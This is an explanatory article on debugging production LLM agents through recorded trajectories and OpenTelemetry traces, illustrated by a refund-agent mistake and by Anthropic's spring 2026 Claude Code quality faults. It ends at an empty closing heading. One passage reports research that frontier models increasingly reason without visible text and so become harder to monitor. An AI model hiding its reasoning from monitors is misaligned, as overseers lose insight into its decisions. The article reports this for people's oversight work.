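# Monitoring and improving LLM agents in production through trajectory-level debugging

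## Deployed agents and why their failures are hard to trace

Trajectory-level debugging means finding and correcting faults in an AI agent by studying the step-by-step record of what it did. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any software the model can use, such as an order database or a program that sends email. Companies run agents for customers and for their own staff. Some prepare insurance approvals, while others answer personnel questions or help engineers sort through alerts when a website breaks down.

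The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else, including building prompts, running tools and managing memory. At each step, the harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with a message or a request to call a tool, for example to look up a customer's orders. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle continues until the model stops requesting tools or the harness reaches a preset limit. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ, and any test of an agent tests the model and harness together.

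A trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one agent run. Engineers usually store it as a trace, which consists of linked, timed units called spans that each cover one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that companies should base both testing and debugging on trajectories. Any agent can produce a trajectory, even if it runs on a closed model, and many failures are visible only there.

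### A refund that went wrong

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. One of its runs goes like this:

1. A customer asks for a refund on broken headphones.
2. The agent notes the wrong purchase month, which it never uses.
3. The agent looks up the customer's orders, and the lookup returns two.
4. The agent picks the wrong order, the older one.
5. The policy tool returns a 30-day limit for refunds.
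6. The agent concludes that the order is too old.
7. It refuses the refund.
8. It closes the ticket for good.

Every call reports success because the lookup returned the customer's orders, the policy tool returned the policy, and the ticket closed. But the headphones were in the newer order, which was still within the 30 days, so the shop owed the customer a refund.

Steps 2 and 4 both contain a mistake, and only the one in step 4 matters. Had the agent noted the right month, the run would have ended the same way. Had it picked the newer order, the same policy and the same reasoning would have led to a refund. Step 6 is sound reasoning about the wrong order. Step 4 is the decisive error: the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. (Researchers do not all define the faulty step this way.)

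Failure attribution means identifying which step, agent or component caused a run to fail. The usual metric is step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method selects the same faulty step as the reference label. A method that attributed the refund to step 7 would score zero on this run, even though the customer would complain about that step.

### How agent failures differ from ordinary bugs

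When a conventional program breaks, it often raises an exception that stops execution and points the programmer to a line of code. Ordinary software has silent bugs too, so the difference is one of degree, but an agent can go badly wrong without any component malfunctioning. The refund run raises no exception, and a shop that measures its agent by the number of closed tickets would count the run as a success.

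Checking the agent's report against the facts helps in some cases. In an engineering article of January 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its run by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a query can confirm. The same check would miss the refund failure, because the shop's database would match the agent's report of a refused request and a closed ticket. To see that failure, someone has to know which order the headphones came from.

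Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. Huo and colleagues consider it especially acute for agents, because one request can have many acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking. A test that compared each reply with a single expected text would reject many correct replies.

Runs also vary because language models generate text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different tool calls. Suppose the refund agent picks the wrong order in one run out of ten. An engineer who reruns the customer's request once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct refund, and may well close the complaint as a fluke. Yet if eight customers send similar requests, and the runs are independent, the chance that all eight get the right answer is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. *ReliabilityBench*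 (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that use tools and talk with users, in which agents that solved 60% of tasks on a single attempt could show only 25% consistency over several attempts. Those results don't show how current models perform, but one clean rerun is still weak evidence that an agent is reliable. When a run does fail, Huo and colleagues note, developers may be unable to tell a real defect from an accident of sampling or a temporary condition in the environment.

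Failures are also hard to trace because the effect of a mistake may appear many steps later. In the refund run, three steps separate the wrong choice from the refusal. Huo and colleagues describe trajectories of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. By then, many later decisions depend on it, and each can look reasonable by itself. Agents that resolve issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps. The record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and most of that text is irrelevant to the failure. Someone who reads backwards from the end has to go through many consequences of the mistake before reaching it.

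Even after the cause is found, it can be unclear what to change. In an ordinary program, the faulty line is usually the place to fix. But step 4 of the refund run is a choice the model made, and several repairs could prevent it. A repair is a proposed correction to a step, prompt, tool or model, meant to prevent a failure. The shop could instruct the agent to ask the customer whenever a lookup returns more than one order, make the lookup tool return product names, or retrain the model on cases like this one. Any of these would also affect runs that go well. For example, an agent that asks whenever it finds more than one order will annoy customers whose requests were clear. A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change to the model, the prompt or the harness. Because agents fail silently, regressions can be silent too.

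### The working loop

Teams that debug through trajectories work in a loop. They record runs and search the records for failures, starting from customer complaints, automatic alerts on odd patterns such as a repeated tool call, or the verdicts of an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades or diagnoses an agent's output or trajectory. They attribute each failure to a step or a component. They can test that diagnosis by replay, which means restarting a recorded run from a chosen step, with or without a change, to see how it ends. If the refund run restarts at step 4 with the newer order and ends in a refund, that is strong evidence that step 4 caused the failure. They then make a change and check it for both improvement and regressions, either on stored cases or in an online comparison (an A/B test), which serves two versions to different users at the same time and compares the outcomes.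 The new version's runs become the next round of records.

A failure at an early stage of the loop undermines the later ones. If the shop never kept the result of the order lookup, nobody can see afterwards that there were two orders to choose from. Huo and colleagues advise companies to keep trajectories for at least the length of a rollout, indexed by task, date and outcome, and to match every user complaint with the trajectory behind it. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers could locate failures and address their causes after they added tracing to the production version of Claude's Research feature. Research also made releases harder, because its runs are long and a software update could reach an agent in the middle of its work.

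Many teams can record what their agents do but don't routinely check it. Commercial monitoring products show tool calls and intermediate decisions in detail, but Huo and colleagues observe that these products are separate from the test suites developers run before a release. An engineer who finds a fault in a trajectory and fixes it rarely turns the finding into an automated test, so the next prompt change can bring the fault back unnoticed.

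### How companies ran their agents in 2025

Companies seldom publish how they build and check their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected first-hand accounts between April and November 2025. They held 20 in-depth interviews with groups that had an agent in production or in a pilot, and surveyed 306 practitioners. They then narrowed the survey to 86 deployed systems, again including pilots.

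Three figures from the study circulate widely, and each has a different base:

- 68% of systems run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes. This comes from 60 survey answers. In 47% of systems the agent takes fewer than five steps.
- 70% rely on prompting off-the-shelf models, without further training of the model's weights. This is 14 of the 20 interviewed teams.
- 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. This comes from 31 survey answers to a question that allowed several choices, so strictly it counts the teams that use human checks at all. That human checks come first is the researchers' reading, and the interviews support it.

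In response to the same question, 52% reported using model-based checks such as LLM judges. Every interviewed team with an LLM judge also used human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

The refund agent's eight-step run is of ordinary length by these numbers, short enough for a person to read in full. Its freedom at step 8 is less typical, since the customer-facing systems that Pan and colleagues studied ran under particularly tight restrictions, including mandatory human approval at critical steps. Approval might not have prevented the mistake, though, because a reviewer who saw only the proposed refusal would have found a polite message that applied a real policy. The reviewer would have needed the result of step 3 to notice anything wrong.

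Reliability was the main difficulty. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance, the category that includes reliability, as their top challenge, compared with 3% for governance. Yet 15 of the 20 interviewed teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production. Many tasks have no quick test of correctness. Developers can check a coding agent's work by compiling it and running tests, but the team behind an insurance agent learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on language models, describes teams at a similar stage, moving from informal "vibe checks" to systematic evaluation.

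According to the interviews, few teams train their own models because further training takes a lot of work and the team has to repeat it when the provider replaces the underlying model. Even teams that only write prompts have trouble with upgrades, because their prompts and tests are fitted to the behavior of one model. A newer, more capable model can break a working agent, so some teams keep the old model running beside the new one.

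Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the researchers found them largely through professional networks and agent-focused events. They distributed the survey through Berkeley events, an industry meetup and social media. Because the study set out to learn from successful deployments, it largely leaves out abandoned projects. Stronger models have also since replaced those in use at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

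### Newer evidence from 2026

Later interview studies found that organisations still limited their agents' autonomy. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) placed the practices of twelve companies on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. The most advanced production use reached level 1 in seven companies, level 2 in four and level 3 in one. At level 2, agents handled bounded jobs such as code review or log analysis, and people or tests checked the output before it went further. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026), the closest of these studies to the Berkeley-led one in breadth, summarises interviews for the OECD with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set checkpoint, where a person reviews or approves its work before it continues.

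Trade-press surveys support the same conclusion, but on weaker evidence. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, which found that use of agents at work had risen sharply within a year, while most organisations still limited what agents could do alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) is relevant to the last stage of the loop. It reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some production changes based on automated evaluation alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may partly reflect who responded, so the August level deserves more attention than the change.

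Usage logs avoid the problem of self-reporting but cover a narrower range of agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, so trajectories far longer than the refund run were already part of everyday use. This average and the 68% figure don't form a trend, because the average covers a single coding product, while the 68% figure describes how long agents of many kinds may run before a person steps in.

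Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls, not limited to coding, that customers' agents made through the company's API. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context and could not see any later review in customers' own systems. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to the difficulty of approving each step as the number of steps grows.

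## Recording agent runs with OpenTelemetry

Debugging from trajectories depends on what the harness recorded during the run. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes a shared format for these records, called traces, and code libraries for producing them. No single vendor controls the format, so a company can record its agent once and read the traces in whichever monitoring product it prefers. Engineers have long used traces to follow a request through a web service, where one click may set off calls to dozens of programs. An agent run similarly involves a series of model and tool calls.

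### A run as a tree of spans

Each span has a name, a start time, an end time and an identifier. It also holds the identifiers of its trace and its parent, the span that started it. The harness passes these identifiers to each new operation it starts, and a monitoring product later uses them to rebuild the tree of spans. Everything else goes into attributes, which are named values such as the model or the number of tokens. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions standardize the names of spans and attributes so that one query can cover traces from different libraries.

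Three types of span cover most agent runs. An `invoke_agent` span, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines, represents the whole run. Under it come a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The refund run might produce the following tree (the figures are invented, and "model-a" stands for the model's name):

| Span | Parent | Name | Duration | Tokens in / out | Content, if recorded |
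|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent refund_agent` | 7.4 s | 5,100 / 230 | Customer's request and final reply |
| 2 | 1 | `chat model-a` | 1.9 s | 1,500 / 60 | Output: wrong purchase month; request for order lookup |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool lookup_orders` | 0.3 s | – | Result: order 1041 (3 March), order 1187 (20 May) |
| 4 | 1 | `chat model-a` | 2.1 s | 1,700 / 50 | Output: request for the policy on order 1041 |
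| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool get_refund_policy` | 0.2 s | – | Arguments: order 1041. Result: 30-day limit |
| 6 | 1 | `chat model-a` | 2.6 s | 1,900 / 120 | Output: order too old; refusal; request to close the ticket |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool close_ticket` | 0.2 s | – | Result: ticket closed |

The eight steps of the run don't match the spans one to one. The decisive error, choosing the older order, has no span of its own. It appears in the output of span 4 and again in the arguments of span 5, where the order number is 1041 instead of 1187.

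In many real traces the last column would be empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results opt-in, because they can be sensitive and prompts and outputs are often large. A span has an error attribute only if its operation ended in an error. With default settings, the shop would therefore store seven spans with ordinary durations and no errors, just as it would for a correct refusal.

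Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Agent System Operations*. An agent that handles expense claims classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it, while every span completes successfully. Another of their examples, a medical scheduling agent, makes a mistake that would be easier to catch from the spans alone. It has to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but it cancels first and then finds no free slot. The order of the spans shows the mistake, provided someone has written down the rule.

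The `invoke_agent` span has fields for the agent's version, the model the harness requested and the model that generated the response. If complaints rise after a release, an engineer can use these fields to separate runs of the old version from runs of the new one. The version field is empty unless the application supplies the version.

### How settled the AI conventions are

Traces and spans are established technology, but the names for AI operations are still changing. OpenTelemetry marks its AI conventions as "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to these conventions in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.41 split the `invoke_agent` span in two to distinguish agents that run as a remote service from agents that run inside the calling program.

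According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved the AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop on their own schedule. That repository had no official release as of 21 August. The old location now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that links to the new one.

OpenTelemetry advises libraries that already follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep their old names by default and switch to the new ones only if the user asks. This keeps updates from breaking existing dashboards. But a company that uses two libraries may get `gen_ai.system` from one and `gen_ai.provider.name` from the other, and a search for only one name will miss some runs.

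Each new agent framework also needs its own recording code, which takes substantial engineering time to write. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which a team of agents does much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code, then check the telemetry with a tool called Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code.

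### Trace export from the Claude Platform

In October 2026 Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announces traces from the Messages API, which a developer's own harness uses to call a model; from the Claude code libraries; and from Managed Agents, whose harness Anthropic runs. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the feature began as a public beta and sends traces to the monitoring tools developers already use. In November Anthropic added Databricks MLflow as a destination. Daws (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* that Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, can be added through configuration alone.

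Export matters most for Managed Agents, because the harness runs on the provider's servers. Customers can't add recording code to it, so they depend on the provider to see the steps between request and reply. With the Messages API, Anthropic can supply a span for the model call, but the refund agent's order lookup would run in the shop's own code, so the shop would have to record that span itself.

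According to Anthropic's documentation, the Agent SDK can export traces, metrics and log events to any system that accepts the OpenTelemetry Protocol. In Claude Code, spans link each user prompt to the model requests and tool executions it triggered, though Anthropic labels tracing as beta.

### Where, what and how to log

A team using a standard format must still decide what to record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026. For the 16 studies mainly about logging, it compares where, what and how systems record.

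A system can record individual calls, the run that connects them, or the messages that pass between agents and other components. If the shop logged only individual calls, nothing in the log would connect the lookup that returned two orders to the refusal that followed. Most of the systems in the survey do connect the calls of a run. They are less consistent about messages between agents, for which the log must show which agent passed what to which, as well as what each agent did. Suppose the shop used one agent to pick the order and another to apply the policy. The second agent's record would show no error, since it received order 1041 and applied the correct rule to it. An engineer would need the link to the first agent's message to find the mistake.

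As for content, the survey distinguishes five kinds of information:

- the identity and state of the agents involved
- the inputs and results of each operation
- measurements such as time, tokens and cost
- reasoning
- permissions

Fewer systems record reasoning and permissions than the other fields. A harness can collect inputs, outputs and timings by observing the run, but it can record reasoning only if it appears in the output, and permissions only if they are attached to each action.

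### Inside the harness or at its boundary

Most systems record from inside the harness. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that wraps each public method of an agent while the program is running, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. The wrapper writes a start event, runs the original method, and then writes a completion event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an error event and passes the error on, so the program behaves as it would without the wrapper. The package also patches common libraries for web requests and databases, so that calls to outside systems produce their own spans.

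However, the wrapper keeps only a summary. For the order lookup, an engineer reading an entry such as "list, two items" could see that the agent had a choice, but not what the options were. The paper contains no experiment, so its claim of low overhead is based only on the design.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that also records from inside, but for several agents working together. A developer marks a few points in an existing workflow. A session span covers the whole task, segment spans cover its phases, and agent-step spans cover each agent's turns. Model calls and tool calls have their own spans, and every message has a send span and a receive span that include the names of both agents. The sender can put the trace identifiers into the message for the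 receiver to read, which keeps the trace connected across the handover. The tool stores a short preview and a hash instead of the full text. An engineer can compare hashes to check whether two texts are identical without keeping either text.

Developers can also use the same marked points to introduce faults on purpose. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They ran each of 30 tasks five times per condition. The delayed runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for much of the average. The delay doesn't change the text the agents read, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference. In a demonstration with two agents, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

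The alternative is to intercept traffic at the boundary of the harness. AgentSight, one of the systems in the survey, uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the operating system's kernel. It observes exchanges with the model and their effects on the system without modifying the agent. Other systems place a gateway between agents and their tools. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool, which captures traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. Users can start with request rates, errors and delays, though all of these would have looked normal for the refund run.

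Monitoring at the boundary can catch activity that the harness never reports, such as a tool's script deleting a file. But it records a database query or web request without identifying the agent or step responsible, so someone has to match these records with the harness's own afterwards. Recording code inside the harness can capture that context, but only if the framework exposes it. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that only a few systems combine the two methods.

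### The cost of keeping everything

If a team turns on content recording, the input messages attribute contains the chat history sent to the model. Because the harness resends the conversation with every call, each new `chat` span repeats the messages in earlier spans.

Take a run of 40 steps, each with one model call, in which every step adds 1,000 tokens. The first call has an input of 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 40,000. Logging every input in full stores

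1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,000 × (40 × 41) / 2 = 820,000 tokens.

Storing only what each step adds takes 40,000 tokens for a 40-step run, about a twentieth of what full logging takes. For a run of n steps, full logging stores (n + 1) / 2 times as many tokens, so the difference grows with the length of the run. At 200 steps, the upper end of the range that Huo and colleagues describe, full logging would store 20.1 million tokens, compared with 200,000. At roughly four bytes per token, 10,000 40-step runs would take up about 33 gigabytes a day with full logging and 1.6 gigabytes without the repetition.

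The smaller record is equivalent only if the harness does nothing but append messages. Many harnesses also shorten long conversations by dropping or summarising old messages. Suppose the refund agent's harness had condensed the lookup result to "customer has an order from March". A log of additions would still contain both orders, so an engineer who rebuilt the input from it would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to use an order that was missing from the input it received. The harness should therefore log these changes too. It could also store a 32-byte hash of each complete input so engineers can check whether a rebuilt input matches the original.

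OpenTelemetry offers teams three ways to handle content. The default is not to record it. Teams can also record it on the spans, which suits test environments and other cases where the volume is manageable and privacy is not an obstacle. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. In spring 2026, the conventions still had no common way of writing that reference.

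### What sampling and truncation lose

Sampling keeps only a fraction of traces. A sampler that decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace can use only what the harness knows by then. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model and server address as attributes that can matter for this decision, but none of them indicates whether the run will fail. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a day, of which ten go wrong, and keeps 1% of traces at random. It would then store a failed run about once every ten days. If a customer complains about a particular run, there is a 99% chance that its trace was not kept.

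A team can instead wait until the run ends and keep every trace with an error or an unusual duration. That works for crashes and timeouts, but it would discard the refund run, which had neither. Separate content storage can help, because OpenTelemetry advises libraries to pass content to it regardless of the sampling decision. The text of an unsampled run may then be kept without its tree, and engineers can reconstruct the run only if whoever sets up the storage keeps the identifiers with the text.

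Truncation shortens individual messages, either by choice or because the monitoring product limits attribute size. A truncated message can do more harm than a missing trace. If the shop cut off the lookup result after the first order, the trace would contain only order 1041. Step 4 would look correct, and an engineer would probably conclude that the refusal was correct too.

### What a trace leaves out or exposes

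Even a complete trace contains only what passed between the agent and its tools. Span 3 holds the two orders that the lookup returned but not the database itself, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Wang, Pei and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints of the agent's memory and environment at each step, which a team could also use to restart the run. They planted a fault in 72 of 96 runs and gave an automatic detector the messages, tool calls, errors and snapshots of the state. It flagged all 72 and none of the 24 clean runs. Every setup recorded the same data, so the result doesn't show how much the snapshots contributed. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those in live traffic.

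Traces usually don't record the agent's permissions either. OpenTelemetry's listed attributes for a tool span include the tool's name, arguments and result, but none for permissions. The refund trace shows that the agent closed the ticket, but not whether the shop allowed it to do so without approval. One system in the survey uses a shared gateway to link each action to its authorisation.

Recording more content means storing more personal data, which OpenTelemetry warns is likely to appear in input and output messages. If the log keeps the full input of every model call, an address in the customer's first message would appear in all 40 calls of the long run above, and the company would have to find every copy if the customer asked for deletion. Keeping the text in a separate store allows stricter access rules and gives the company one place to delete it. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry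 collector* describes how Claude in Microsoft's office programs can send prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs to a collector run by the organization using Claude, which then controls how long to keep the data and how to encrypt it.

Messages between agents are easy to overlook in a privacy review because customers never see them. However, one agent may copy a customer's details into its instructions to another. A message preview like those llmmas-otel stores can include a name in its first few words. Hashing hides the text, but if the text is short and predictable, such as an order number, anyone with access to the hash can recover it by hashing every possible number until one matches.

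A trace also can't contain reasoning that the model never writes down. AgentTrace logs reasoning as a separate event only when the model's output includes a marked section for it, and otherwise passes the output through unchanged. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Some tools, including Watson from the survey, use another model to infer possible explanations from the inputs and outputs. For the refund run, such a tool might suggest that the agent took the first order on the list, but an engineer would still have to test whether rearranging the list changes the agent's choice.

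## The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 that tests missed

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Some found it forgetful or less intelligent, and others reached their usage limits faster than before. On April 23, the company traced the complaints to three separate product changes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, but not customers who called the models directly through the API.

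| Change | Live in 2026 | Models | Sessions it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Repeated erasure of reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new instructions |

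### Lower default effort

An effort setting controls how much Claude models reason in text before they act. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. The model then thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen to some users. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default on March 4.

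Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News that a dialog had announced the change and let users opt out. One user replied that they had noticed the change only when output quality collapsed, and had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. After further complaints, it reversed the decision on April 7.

### Reasoning erased on every turn

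Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. It also caches each call's processed input for the next call, which makes calls in quick succession cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops this input, and the next call has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme case from Cherny, in which a user who returns to a 900,000-token session after an hour can use a significant part of a usage limit on one message.

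On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to make it cheaper to resume an idle session. After an hour's pause, the harness was supposed to leave old reasoning out of one request, then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, every later request made the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of a tool call, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared. The agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its course, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why usage limits ran out early.

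Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10.

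A trace that stored only what each step added, with no record of what the harness removed, could have hidden this bug as well.

### An instruction to be brief

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions the harness sends with each call. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression.

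During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the word limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit lowered performance. The model may use the text between tool calls to plan and check its work, in which case a word limit would leave less room for both.

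A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, the agent solves about 70% of them, and engineers run each task once with each prompt. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two prompts is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. A true loss of three points would barely stand out from chance. Halving the standard error would take about 2,000 tasks.

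### Why the faults looked like one decline

Three hypothetical Opus 4.6 users would report different symptoms and starting dates. Ana leaves the effort setting alone and works in short sessions, so her agent gets worse on March 4, recovers on April 7 and dips again on April 16. Ben has chosen high effort but leaves sessions open over lunch, so his trouble starts on March 26. Chloe has also chosen high effort but never pauses for an hour, so she notices nothing until April 16.

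Aggregate metrics also make the fault harder to detect. Suppose one session in ten goes idle for an hour, and the caching bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 20%. The failure rate across all sessions rises only from 10% to 11%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation.

Anthropic started looking into the reports in early March but at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. It had the same difficulty in August 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company said its evaluations had missed those bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*).

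According to InfoQ, internal evaluations and staff use caught none of the three faults of 2026, though this is a little harsh about the effort setting. Tests had shown a small loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The other two faults did reveal gaps in testing. The caching bug appeared only after an hour's pause, which there is little reason to include in an automated test, and the evaluations for the brevity instruction were too narrow.

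### What users contributed

Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the problems by sending reports through the `/feedback` command or posting specific, reproducible examples online. According to the 2025 passage that Willison quotes, privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A report can therefore give engineers a trajectory they couldn't otherwise read.

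In April, bcherny described reading five sessions that a user had submitted. Telemetry showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the lower default effort setting as the cause. The model produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model sets how long it reasons, and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another kept getting poor results. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes, so the three changes it lists may not account for every complaint.

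Another user, benvanik (2026), posted an audit of a much larger set of records, 6,852 Claude Code session files, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, and Claude wrote the analysis. Between early February and mid-March, the files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

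The audit blamed a rollout that hid the model's reasoning from the logs, but Cherny replied that this changed only the display. The ratio of reads to edits had already dropped to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The user had also gone from running at most three sessions at once to ten or more. The traces show a large change in behaviour, but because the audit compared calendar periods, it couldn't separate the effects of a new model, a new setting and a new way of working.

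### Analysis: a comparison that could have separated the causes

Anthropic doesn't report comparing traces by version and session during the investigation, but the dates and mechanisms it published are enough to infer which comparisons would have helped. Anthropic now documents that Claude Code's telemetry includes a session identifier and, for each request, the effort level and the number of tokens read from and written to the cache. Some of these fields may have been added after the incident.

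The caching bug would have been the easiest to isolate, because finding it required no judgement about quality. An engineer could have looked for sessions with gaps of more than an hour and compared the requests before and after each gap. Normally, in a session of 100,000 tokens, the first request after the gap writes about 100,000 tokens to the cache, and the next request reads most of them back. With the bug, later requests would have kept writing large numbers of tokens to the cache. If this pattern had appeared only in versions released from March 26 onwards, the engineer would have known roughly which code to inspect.

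To check the effort setting, the engineer would compare only sessions without a long gap, grouped by recorded effort. Users who had already chosen high effort should show no change on March 4. Comparing medium with high directly would be less reliable, because people who choose high effort may bring harder tasks. Following the same users across the change, or randomly assigning users to each setting, would be safer.

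The brevity instruction arrived on April 16, the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing all sessions before and after that date would mix the effects of a new prompt and a new model. Opus 4.6 also received the prompt, so its sessions are the better test. Their text between tool calls should become shorter at every effort level, with or without a pause. A stored copy of the system prompt would show which line was responsible. It could also settle a Reddit user's claim, reported by InfoQ, that brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

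Research on other versions suggests that such differences appear in traces. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 35.5 actions per run at medium effort and 39.8 at high effort. They also compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of behaviour, such as how often the agent ran tests.

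As a control, they split the runs of a single agent into two random halves. At least one of the six measures differed by chance in 31% of the splits. At least three differed in only 0.8% of the splits, compared with 97% of the real pairs. A team should therefore compare a version with itself before it trusts a difference between versions. It also has to think of the right way to divide the sessions, and idle time was not an obvious candidate in March.

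### What Anthropic changed

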